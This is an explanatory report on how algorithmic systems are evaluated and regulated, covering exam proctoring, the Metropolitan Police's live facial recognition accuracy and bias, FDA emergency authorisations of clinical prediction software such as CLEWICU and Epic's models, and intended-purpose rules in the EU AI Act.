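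A week before the ruling, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published its own test of Proctorio's face detection, which worked significantly worse on Black faces. Proctorio objected that none of the images came from a webcam, so the test did not represent a real exam. The objection was reasonable, but Proctorio had refused to share its own audit with RTL Nieuws, which might have settled the question.

Some universities tried to keep proctoring temporary. The University of Amsterdam's May 2020 decision covered only the Covid-19 crisis, and only exams with no suitable alternative (Eskens, 2021). Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences later restricted proctoring to students whose programme requires them to study abroad, and each faculty must apply for permission. By October 2023, other Dutch institutions had extended its use to entrance exams and students on internships abroad, according to PONT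 Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023). These uses are sensible for people who cannot come to campus, but an applicant whose login fails may lose a place on a course and has no lecturer to contact for help.

The accountancy body ACCA, which had introduced remote exams during the pandemic, announced in December 2025 that it would stop offering them in most cases from March 2026. It said that cheating, increasingly with the help of AI, was outpacing the safeguards. Proctorio had missed all six cheaters in an earlier test by Bergmans and colleagues, although those students had no help from AI.

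## From pilot to routine use in British live facial recognition

ACCA gave up most of its remote exams, but London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) kept expanding its use of live facial recognition, which it had introduced as an experiment. The force tried the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016, adopted it for routine use in January 2020 and deployed it almost 300 times between January and mid-October 2026. Parliament has never passed a law specifically about the technology, so no sunset clause has forced a vote on its use.

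### Templates, watchlists and thresholds

*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the Met's policy, describes how the system works. The software converts each watchlist photograph into a template, a set of numbers representing the features of a face. It also makes a template for everyone who enters the "zone of recognition", the area where a camera gets usable images. It then compares each passer-by's template with every watchlist template and gives each pair a similarity score.

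If a score exceeds a set threshold, officers receive an alert with both images and decide whether to approach the person. Otherwise the software deletes the passer-by's template immediately. The score is not a probability, so a threshold of 0.64 does not mean that a match is 64% likely to be right.

The number of false alerts depends on the crowd and the watchlist as well as on the software:

expected false alerts ≈ passers-by × watchlist size × false-match rate per comparison

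Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 60 million. If 30,000 people walk past a watchlist of 10,000, it makes 300 million comparisons and raises about five false alerts. Doubling the watchlist to 20,000 would raise about ten, and doubling the crowd as well would raise about 20. The number of correct alerts may not grow at the same rate, because adding people who never visit the area to the watchlist produces only more false alerts.

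As with other alert software, a higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed people.

### Ten trials and the Bridges ruling

The Met ran ten trials up to February 2019, two of them at the Carnival, according to The Register (2019). In the final trials, the watchlists contained only people wanted for violent offences, according to a Met statement in Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial of live* (2019).

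Fussey and Murray (2019), two University of Essex academics, had access to the last six trials. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial*, they could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. Officers had dismissed 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, 14 of them wrongly, so the human check let many errors through. Fussey and Murray also criticised the trials' design because the force had no clear plan for finding out whether the technology was useful to policing.

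*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the Met commissioned the study but attacked its findings. The disagreement was partly about what to divide the errors by. Older versions of the software gave false alerts for about 0.1% of passers-by and recognised about 72% of the watchlisted people who walked past. Because few people in a crowd are on the watchlist, most alerts can still be wrong at those rates.

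The Met had already begun routine use when the Court of Appeal ruled on the technology in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had challenged South Wales Police, which began using live facial recognition around the 2017 Champions League final. The judges found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required". They also found that the force had done too little to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

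The judges did not ban the technology and thought its effect on Bridges himself was negligible. Police forces could therefore keep using it if they wrote clearer policies and checked for bias.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office later funded such a check by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how 405 volunteers walked through the crowd at five real deployments in July and August 2022. Three of the deployments were on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Most volunteers came from agencies for film extras, and some were police cadets aged 12 to 18.

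The volunteers were not on the police watchlists that day. NPL later replayed the footage and compared it with the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 custody images, far more than any police watchlist contains. NPL needed so many because false matches are rare. The custody images included equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

The table shows results from about 4,000 walks. The last two columns give the false-alert rate scaled down to smaller watchlists, assuming it falls in proportion to watchlist size.

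| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False-alert rate, 178,000 images | False alerts per 30,000 people, watchlist of 10,000 | False alerts per 30,000 people, watchlist of 18,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 19 | 36 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 8 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 4 | 8 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.64 | 79% | None seen | None expected | None expected |

Mansfield's headline result differs slightly because NPL also adjusted how readily the software detects a face. At a threshold of 0.60, this adjustment raised recognition to 89% and the false-alert rate to about one in 6,000 passers-by for a watchlist of 10,000.

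Conditions were favourable in some respects, as all five days were bright and sunny and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. The study did not assess people in face masks. NPL used the same 2022 data to test a rival product, Corsight's Apollo 4 (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). This makes the products easier to compare, but both sets of results depend on the same few summer days.

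Mansfield found no statistically significant difference in recognition by sex or ethnicity at a face-match threshold of 0.60. The software recognised Black women 83% of the time and the other groups 90%, a gap just short of significance.

False alerts were less evenly spread. At 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 volunteers, 22 of them Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. At 0.60, with the adjusted settings, it falsely matched seven people, too few for Mansfield to find a significant imbalance. But none of the seven was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. If ethnicity made no difference, that would happen about 1.5% of the time. This is a rough calculation on a comparison chosen after seeing the results, so it does not prove bias at 0.60, but it is a reason not to conclude from the lack of a significant imbalance that ethnicity made no difference.

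### The settings now in use

The Met used a threshold of 0.60 from January 2020 until June 2024 and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. Its watchlists have also grown. The four earlier deployments with the 72% recognition rate used lists of 2,000 to 4,000 images, and no Met watchlist had reached 10,000 images by the time of the NPL test. In 2026 its watchlists ranged from about 14,900 to 18,800. They can now include people suspected of theft, drug or immigration offences, and people under certain court orders.

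The higher threshold has more than offset the effect of a watchlist nearly twice as long, which should produce nearly twice as many false alerts. Entries up to 16 October in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) total about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts, 1,500 arrests and 17 confirmed false alerts, or about one false alert for every 270,000 faces. From January to early September 2024, when the force mostly used the lower threshold, there was one for every 33,435.

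Even that older figure is about five times better than Mansfield's estimate of one in 6,000. One possible reason is that the volunteers walked straight towards the cameras, while many people in a real crowd look away. The operational record is much better evidence about false alerts than 4,000 walks could be, but it doesn't include missed people. The 79% from the NPL test is therefore still the best available estimate of the share of watchlisted passers-by the software recognises at 0.64. The higher figure of 89% is for a setting that the Met no longer uses.

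The police have a strong case for the technology if it is judged by arrests and false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, about a quarter of them for violence against women and girls, and more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned. More than three million faces passed the cameras in 2025, and there were 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Some of those arrested might have been caught without the technology, but the figures do not show how many.

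Critics such as Big Brother Watch object that most people the system flags are not wanted for arrest (*The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners*). The figures support this. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, and the force recorded 2,077 alerts in that time, so fewer than half led to an arrest. But many of the other alerts may be for people under court orders whom officers only want to check, so an alert without an arrest is not necessarily a mistake.

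According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten people whom the system falsely flagged in the same year were Black. The Met replied that the sample was small. Nobody knows what share of passers-by were Black, because the software deletes unmatched faces. But even in a sample of ten, chance alone would produce at least eight Black people only about once in 300 times if a third of passers-by were Black, and about once in 18 times if half were.

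The make-up of the watchlist, rather than the software, may be the cause. If a high proportion of the people on a watchlist are Black, Black passers-by have more chances of a false match, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The Met could check this by comparing the ethnic make-up of each watchlist with that of the people it falsely flagged.

### From Croydon to Oxford Street

The fixed cameras in Croydon do the same job as the Met's camera vans, but staff monitor them remotely, which frees the vans for use elsewhere. The force mounted the cameras on existing street furniture at two places and switched them on only when officers were present. The Metropolitan Police announcement *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* implies that the 173 arrests came from only about 100 hours of operation in six months.

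The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier. This does not show the cameras caused the fall, since crime may also have fallen in places without them. A comparison with similar shopping streets would have been more informative.

The next fixed cameras are for Oxford Street, where the Met planned to start in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). The force already has experience there with vans, and its 2026 log suggests that the cameras will be less productive than in Croydon:

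| Place | Deployments | Faces per alert | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| North End, Croydon | 30 | about 1,500 | about 2,600 |
| On or beside Oxford Street | 13 | about 3,200 | about 5,900 |

Officers on Oxford Street therefore have to scan more than twice as many people for each arrest. The Met's policy makes a deployment harder to justify the more people's rights it affects.

In one respect, the Oxford Street plan has better evidence behind it than the Croydon pilot had, because three of NPL's five test days took place there. On the busiest of those days, the software recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view. Christmas crowds could cause the same problem.

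The Met has also cited a court victory in support of its plans. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the case, arguing that the Met's September 2024 policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras. Officers had stopped Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge in 2024 after the software matched him to his brother.

The policy allows live facial recognition in crime hotspots, at certain security operations and events, and where police have specific intelligence about a wanted person. A hotspot is a small area that ranks in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for how fast crime is rising. Because the ranking is relative, even the safest district has hotspots. An expert for the claimants estimated that 85% of London would qualify once access routes were included, but the judges refused to admit his report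 because they thought it did not help them decide the legal question.

Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim in April 2026. They found that the policy had clear enough rules to prevent arbitrary decisions and that it fixed the faults in the South Wales rules. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not decide whether it was. They also declined to consider permanent cameras like Croydon's, or linking facial recognition to ordinary CCTV, because that "would involve speculation".

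Both soon became concrete plans. Westminster City Council has said it will build live facial recognition into its new CCTV network, according to Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End*. The court ruling, like a test, has a limited scope and does not settle whether the fixed cameras are lawful.

National policy favours expansion. In January 2026 the Home Office announced £11.6 million for live facial recognition and £26 million for a national facial recognition system, Computer Weekly reported. It had opened a consultation on police use of the technology in December 2025. In February 2026 Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, called for an immediate pause (London Assembly, *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, 2026).

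### Stored images and handheld searches

Police also use facial recognition to search stored photographs. A detective submits a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a shop camera, and the software suggests matches from the Police National Database. This software is a different product from the Met's live system, and its bias was much clearer.

National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the database's Cognitec software. At a lenient setting, it wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

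According to documents reported by The Guardian in December 2025, police chiefs ordered a higher threshold in September 2024 because of the bias, then reversed the decision a month later. Forces had complained of losing leads, since the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The loss may have been serious, but those percentages include wrong suggestions as well as right ones. To judge how serious it was, the police would have needed to check how many of the lost matches were correct.

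Police and the Home Office rely on trained staff to review every suggested match. DIGIT reported that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but that this was "more by luck than design". The data protection regulator was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier. The Home Office said it had bought new software in which testers had found no significant bias.

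In November 2026 the Met began letting officers on the street search stored images. A six-month pilot allows 100 officers to photograph suspects with their phones, without consent, and compare the photos with about a million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026). Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that the scans are intrusive.

Mansfield had tested this use as well, and the software put the right person at the top of the list every time. But all those searches were for people in the database. The software had no threshold at the time, so a search for someone without a police record would still have produced a list of lookalikes. Mansfield calculated that a threshold of 0.66 would have removed those false suggestions, except between a pair of identical twins, while losing only five correct matches from more than 1,100 photographs.

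The Met's database is more than five times the size of the one in the test, so it is more likely to contain a close lookalike. The pilot will show how often lookalikes cause errors only if officers record every wrong suggestion, including those they dismiss immediately.

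## Medical software admitted or repurposed in an emergency

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat patients often counts as a medical device, and its maker then normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA allowed some products on weaker evidence than it usually requires. Hospitals also used software they already had on COVID-19 patients, although developers had built it before the disease existed.

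### Emergency use authorisation

An emergency use authorisation lets a company distribute an unapproved medical product, or an approved one for an unapproved use, during a declared emergency. The health secretary first has to declare that circumstances justify it. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), the agency must then conclude that:

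- the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
- the product "may be effective" against it;
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

The second test is weaker than the ordinary one because, in an emergency, it requires only a reasonable belief that the product may work. For a new kind of device, the FDA normally requires reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Most software takes an easier route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

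The FDA attaches conditions to emergency authorization. Makers of unapproved products generally have to report patient harm, keep records, and give staff and patients fact sheets. The agency can also limit who uses the product and on whom.

An authorisation lasts until the health secretary ends the underlying declaration, unless the FDA revokes it earlier, for example because the product turns out not to work. The general public health emergency for Covid-19 expired on 11 May 2023, but device authorisations rest on separate declarations, which continued. According to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*, these will end on 26 December 2026. Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) reports that the health department is ending them because approved Covid-19 treatments are now widely available.

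The French video-analysis trial needed a vote in Parliament for each extension, whereas the American device authorisations continued until one official decided to end them. Some of the American authorisations will have lasted more than six years. MyChesCo's *HHS Sets Timetable to End COVID Emergency Authorizations* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said ending them would reinforce confidence that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted".

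Makers may also be able to continue distribution after the end date. If a maker has applied for ordinary permission and the FDA has accepted the application for review before 26 December, the FDA does not intend to object to continued distribution while it decides.

### CLEWICU's two predictions

On 26 May 2020 the FDA authorised CLEWICU, a machine-learning program from the Israeli company CLEW Medical (FDA, 2020). It uses vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments from hospital records to predict whether intensive care patients will develop respiratory failure (needing a breathing tube) or haemodynamic instability (needing drugs to support the heart or blood pressure) in the next eight hours. The FDA waived its usual quality-system rules for the product while the authorisation lasted.

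CLEW had developed the models on records from two Massachusetts hospitals between 2006 and 2017, and tested them on records from two hospitals in another health system between December 2019 and March 2020. FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020) states that neither set included any Covid-19 patients. The respiratory model caught 53.7% of cases, and only 4.7% of its alerts were correct. The instability model caught 56.9% of cases, and 18.5% of its alerts were correct.

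These figures may not be final. A week after the authorisation, CLEW asked to correct errors in its published test results, and the FDA agreed on 30 June, two weeks after the date on the fact sheet (FDA, 2020).

The FDA thought hospitals could not feasibly limit CLEWICU to Covid-19 patients, so it did not require them to. Four months later it authorised a similar program, COViage, with such a limit. The *COViage Instructions for Use* allow it only for adult inpatients with a positive PCR test. Testing was easier to get by then, which may explain the difference. CLEWICU's wider authorisation fitted its evidence better than a Covid-19 limit would have, since every patient in its test data had been ill with something other than Covid-19.

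CLEW applied for ordinary clearance on 18 March 2020, before it received the emergency authorisation, and the FDA granted the clearance on 9 January 2021. The cleared version predicts instability and also marks patients at low risk of deteriorating. Its approved uses, reproduced in a later decision (FDA, 2024), do not include predicting respiratory failure. CLEWICU's emergency authorisation was still on the agency's list in March 2026, so the prediction most closely tied to Covid-19 was still permitted without ordinary clearance almost three years after the general emergency ended.

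The clearance also had stricter targets, requiring the instability model to reach 60% sensitivity and 10% precision. The version on the emergency fact sheet would have narrowly missed the sensitivity target and beaten the precision target. CLEW may have changed the alert threshold between the fact sheet and the clearance.

In January 2024 the FDA allowed CLEWICU in all critical care areas, including emergency resuscitation rooms and step-down units for patients who no longer need intensive care. Hospitals had asked for this. CLEW argued that the change did not affect safety because the software would run on the same server, staff in those areas had similar training, and installation would be the same.

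That argument covers the software and the operators but not the patients, and both data sets in the application came from intensive care. In the Massachusetts data, the instability model had 63% sensitivity, 93% specificity and 12% precision, which implies a base rate of about 1.5%. If instability were half as common in a step-down unit and nothing else changed, precision would fall to about 6%. The expansion was open and a regulator decided on it, but the published summary includes no measured results from the new settings.

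### Policies without individual reviews

In 2020, the FDA announced policies of temporarily not enforcing certain rules for many other products, including imaging systems, remote monitors and apps for psychiatric disorders. Akili, an American company, used one of these policies to release EndeavorRx, a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, about two months before the FDA authorised it in the ordinary way.

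A company using one of these policies did not need an individual authorisation letter, so outsiders cannot easily count the products. FDA (2023) set out a phased return to normal rules. Over 180 days from 11 May 2023, makers had to resume reporting problems, register their products and then either have an application under review or stop distribution.

The FDA kept one policy, which lets makers of certain non-invasive monitors add remote monitoring without a new 510(k) application. It reissued the policy in October 2023 with no expiry date, according to RAPS's *FDA revises final guidance*. Keeping it may well have been sensible, because the policy covers only some changes to a limited group of devices and remote monitoring is useful outside a pandemic.

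The best figures on how many products moved from emergency to ordinary authorisation concern Covid-19 tests. Medtech Insight's *New FDA List Shows 18 COVID-19 Tests With Traditional Authorization* reported that, besides those 18, more than 400 tests were still on the market under emergency authorisations. By March 2026 the FDA listed 70 entries with ordinary authorisation. Some of the 70 are new products or later versions of tests already on the list, so these figures do not give a conversion rate.

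Fewer AI products for COVID-19 received emergency authorisation than ordinary FDA clearance. The review *Artificial intelligence applications used in the clinical response to COVID-19* counted four with emergency authorisations by December 2021, compared with 11 that had 510(k) clearance and one that the FDA had cleared as a new kind of device.

FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* still listed four predictive or screening tools in March 2026:

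| Tool | Purpose | Ordinary clearance |
|---|---|---|
| CLEWICU | Predicts respiratory failure and instability | For instability, in 2021 |
| COViage | Predicts similar problems in Covid-19 patients | None known |
| ELEFT | Screens for a weak heartbeat | Its owner, Anumana, had a similar program cleared in 2023 |
| Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor | Screens for signs associated with Covid-19 | None known |

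A tool on the list still has permission, but the list does not show whether any hospital uses it, so some of these products may have left the market long ago.

### Epic's models

Hospitals were already using 17 of the 66 AI applications in the review before the pandemic, and they first used them on Covid-19 patients without modification. These 17 included seven of the nine tools for predicting deterioration, and developers did not later modify any of those seven for the disease.

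The Epic Deterioration Index, made by the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Epic built the index on hospital stays from 2012 to 2016. In April 2020 the health news site STAT reported that dozens of hospitals were using it to predict which Covid-19 patients would become critically ill, while many of the hospitals were still trying to find out whether it worked for that.

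Singh, Valley and colleagues later tested the deterioration index at the University of Michigan, in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (2021). Of the 392 hospital stays they followed, 103 ended in intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. The index ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79. A high score was a useful warning, since 74% of the patients who scored 68.8 or more had one of those outcomes. But a score just below that cut-off gave little reassurance, because the high-scoring group made up 14% of patients and included only 39% of those who had one of the outcomes.

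The hospitals that started using the index early were partly right, though they could not have known it at the time. Working without it also had drawbacks, since doctors had no validated tool for the new disease and little experience of it. A reasonable compromise would have been to run the index for a few weeks without showing doctors its scores, and to compare those scores with what happened to patients.

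Epic's sepsis model predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, for which early antibiotics can save the patient. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan from before the pandemic. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own information. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

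The pandemic then changed who was in hospital. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues compared the three weeks before the first Covid-19 cases with the three weeks after. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, although the number of inpatients fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

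Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Covid-19 also causes fever and fast breathing, which resemble signs of sepsis. The patient population had changed while the software and its task stayed the same, which is an example of distribution shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts without checking whether they were correct. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because severe Covid-19 can lead to sepsis. The University of Michigan Hospital nevertheless switched the alerts off in April 2020.

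Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before use, so the 2021 figures are weak evidence of how the current version performs. In a 2024 study of the old model in *NEJM AI*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that it ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. When they counted only predictions from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, the figure was 53%, barely better than chance. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and any hospital testing the new version needs to check whether it does the same.

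### Who may depart from the label

Epic's models did not have FDA clearance. For products that do, the label gives the intended purpose, and using a product for another condition, group of patients or setting is called *off-label use*. The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition, but the maker may not promote a new use without permission.

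| Who | May they depart from the label? | Must they test the new use? |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Not in its marketing, without a new application | Yes, if it wants to market that use |
| Doctor | Yes, when treating a patient | The FDA does not require it, but a careless choice may be malpractice |
| Hospital | In effect yes, through its doctors | The FDA does not generally require it, but a separate rule on discrimination has applied since May 2025 |

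The discrimination rule requires health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use traits such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It does not require them to measure the tools' accuracy.

Since 2021, FDA rules have specified that a company's knowledge of an off-label use does not by itself make that use part of the product's intended purpose. A company that sees hospitals using its software in a new way can avoid a new application by staying silent. An off-label use can therefore spread widely without anyone having a duty to test it.

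A maker's claims can even determine whether its product is a medical device. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explains that a non-invasive product for estimating blood pressure may now count as a general wellness product if its claims concern only wellness and it meets the policy's other conditions. A patient might still use the reading to decide whether to take a pill.

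Doctors have good reason to be left this freedom, because patients with a rare or new disease cannot wait for a maker to finish a trial. In early 2020, almost any treatment for Covid-19 was off-label. But the freedom makes most sense when a doctor is treating one patient and can watch what happens. A hospital that runs a prediction model on every inpatient every 15 minutes has adopted a general policy, and no single doctor sees enough of the results to notice if the model is failing. It seems fair to expect whoever makes that decision to test the model locally.

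At least on paper, emergency authorisations give doctors less room than ordinary clearance to use software beyond its authorised scope, although ordinary clearance rests on stronger evidence. In its letter for CLEWICU, the FDA specified that emergency use "must be consistent with, and may not exceed, the terms of this letter". It also required hospitals to train their staff, keep records of use and report harm.

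### Changes approved in advance

Software changes more often than most medical devices, and filing a new application for every update would be slow. In 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets a maker make specified changes later without applying again. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI software describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

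The FDA approved such a plan for CLEWICU in January 2024. It works as follows:

1. CLEW lists the changes in advance. It may retrain the models for hospitals that record fewer, additional or less frequent kinds of data, and it may retrain them on new patient data to improve performance.
2. It commits to a test method. The training and test data must be completely independent, and the test data must come from at least three geographically diverse sites, none of which supplies more than half.
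3. It commits to pass marks. The instability model needs at least 60% sensitivity and 10% precision, and the low-risk model needs at least 25% sensitivity and 90% specificity.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product.
5. CLEW later makes a listed change and runs the test. If the new model passes, CLEW can release it without a new application.
6. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it alters the intended use in a major way or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

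Suppose CLEW retrains the instability model for hospitals that do not record one of its inputs and tests it on 4,000 patient stays. The numbers here are invented.

| Site | Stays | Patients who became unstable | Correct alerts | False alerts | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800 | 90 | 66 | 400 | 73% | 14% |
| B | 1,200 | 60 | 40 | 260 | 67% | 13% |
| C | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 240 | 40% | 8% |
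| All | 4,000 | 200 | 126 | 900 | 63% | 12% |

The largest site supplies 45% of the stays, which is within the limit, and the combined results meet both thresholds, so CLEW could release the model. If site A had supplied 2,200 of the 4,000 stays, the test would not have met the plan's terms, whatever the results.

The model misses 60% of unstable patients at Site C. The published summary sets minimum figures for a new model but does not state that the model must meet them at every site. The plan also refers to validation when CLEW installs the system at a hospital, which might reveal this failure. Requiring the model to pass at each site would be safer, although small sites would sometimes fail by chance.

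The precision mark is not entirely fixed either, because CLEW will adjust it to the base rate. That is statistically fair to the model, but nurses at a hospital with few unstable patients would still get more false alerts for each real one.

CLEW could not use the plan to extend the software to children, since that would change its approved use. The company also could not use it to change the user interface or the criteria for raising an alert. It would also have to apply to bring back the prediction of respiratory failure.

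A plan that states in advance what evidence a new software version needs keeps anyone from lowering the standard after seeing the results. It deals well with the software version, which is one part of the evaluated scope, but covers operators and consequences much less well. For example, a retrained model could meet every requirement in the plan at a hospital where staff had stopped reading the alerts.

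### Checks after clearance

The FDA's power is mostly over manufacturers. It can refuse an application, require reports of harm and press a company to recall a product. It does not generally inspect how hospitals use cleared software, and it does not require them to test the software on local patients.

Recalls suggest that problems often emerge soon after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. A low number of recalls is hard to interpret because a maker can recall a product only for faults that somebody notices, and a missed case of sepsis may look like an ordinary bad outcome.

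Hospitals do some of the missing testing voluntarily. In a 2023 national survey, about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their electronic records (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*). Of these hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these checks, which leaves the patients of poorer hospitals with less protection.

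Figures were higher in a federal survey for 2024. About four in five hospitals that used predictive AI reported some evaluation of its accuracy, and a similar share reported checks after introducing it. Practice may be improving, but both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital can answer yes after one brief check.

Since January 2025, suppliers of federally certified record systems have had to give hospitals information about the predictive models they supply, including any external validation. Such information would have helped early users of Epic's index. But in December 2025, the health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

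The FDA is still working out what to require after clearance. In August 2026 it shared a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, according to Axios (2026). The paper discusses judging these devices by their competence, somewhat as examiners judge doctors, and raises questions about oversight before and after approval. It is not guidance, and makers do not have to follow it.

CLEW's emergency authorisation required the company to use its software licences to record every health facility that received the program. If the permission for respiratory predictions ends on 26 December, CLEW should therefore know which hospitals to contact.

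## How the EU AI Act ties permission to intended purpose

American device rules depend heavily on the use a maker claims for its product. The European Union's 2024 AI Act takes a similar approach to AI in policing, hiring, education and other fields. Its strictest duties depend on a system's intended purpose, so a new purpose can require a new assessment. Using the system for longer or in a new place often has no legal effect.

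Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 or later. That law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### From intended purpose to monitoring

The Act distinguishes a system's *provider*, who develops it and supplies it under its own name, from its *deployer*, who uses it. The strictest duties cover *high-risk* systems. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. A system is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes ranking job applicants and recognising faces at a distance.

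For a high-risk system, the Act connects the purpose to later use in these steps:

1. The provider states the intended purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documents (Article 3(12)).
2. The provider tests the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit that purpose (Article 9), using data that fit the intended setting (Article 10).
3. A *conformity assessment* checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements (Article 43). Providers do this themselves for most uses in Annex III. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has followed official European standards.
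4. The instructions for use tell the deployer the purpose, the tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it (Article 13).
5. The deployer follows the instructions and monitors the system (Article 26). If following them seems to endanger people's health, safety or rights, the deployer must suspend use and report the problem.
6. The provider collects information about performance for as long as the system is in use (Article 72).

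The definition of intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended text. An intended purpose can therefore cover most of a system's evaluated scope. If the instructions limit a high-risk camera system to outdoor use in daylight, a deployer who uses it in a tunnel breaks Article 26 even without changing the software. But the provider decides how specific the instructions are.

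### When a deployer becomes the provider

A *substantial modification* is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose it was assessed for (Article 3(23)). The modified system needs a new conformity assessment (Article 43(4)), and whoever modified it becomes its legal provider (Article 25(1)(b)). Anyone who makes a system high-risk by giving it a new purpose also becomes its legal provider (Article 25(1)(c)).

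CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer whose hiring software has passed an assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a function that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if they were not anticipated in the original assessment.

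Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the software for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the provider's settings menu. Any of these could change who gets an interview. Whether the law treats such a change as substantial depends largely on what the provider wrote into the first assessment.

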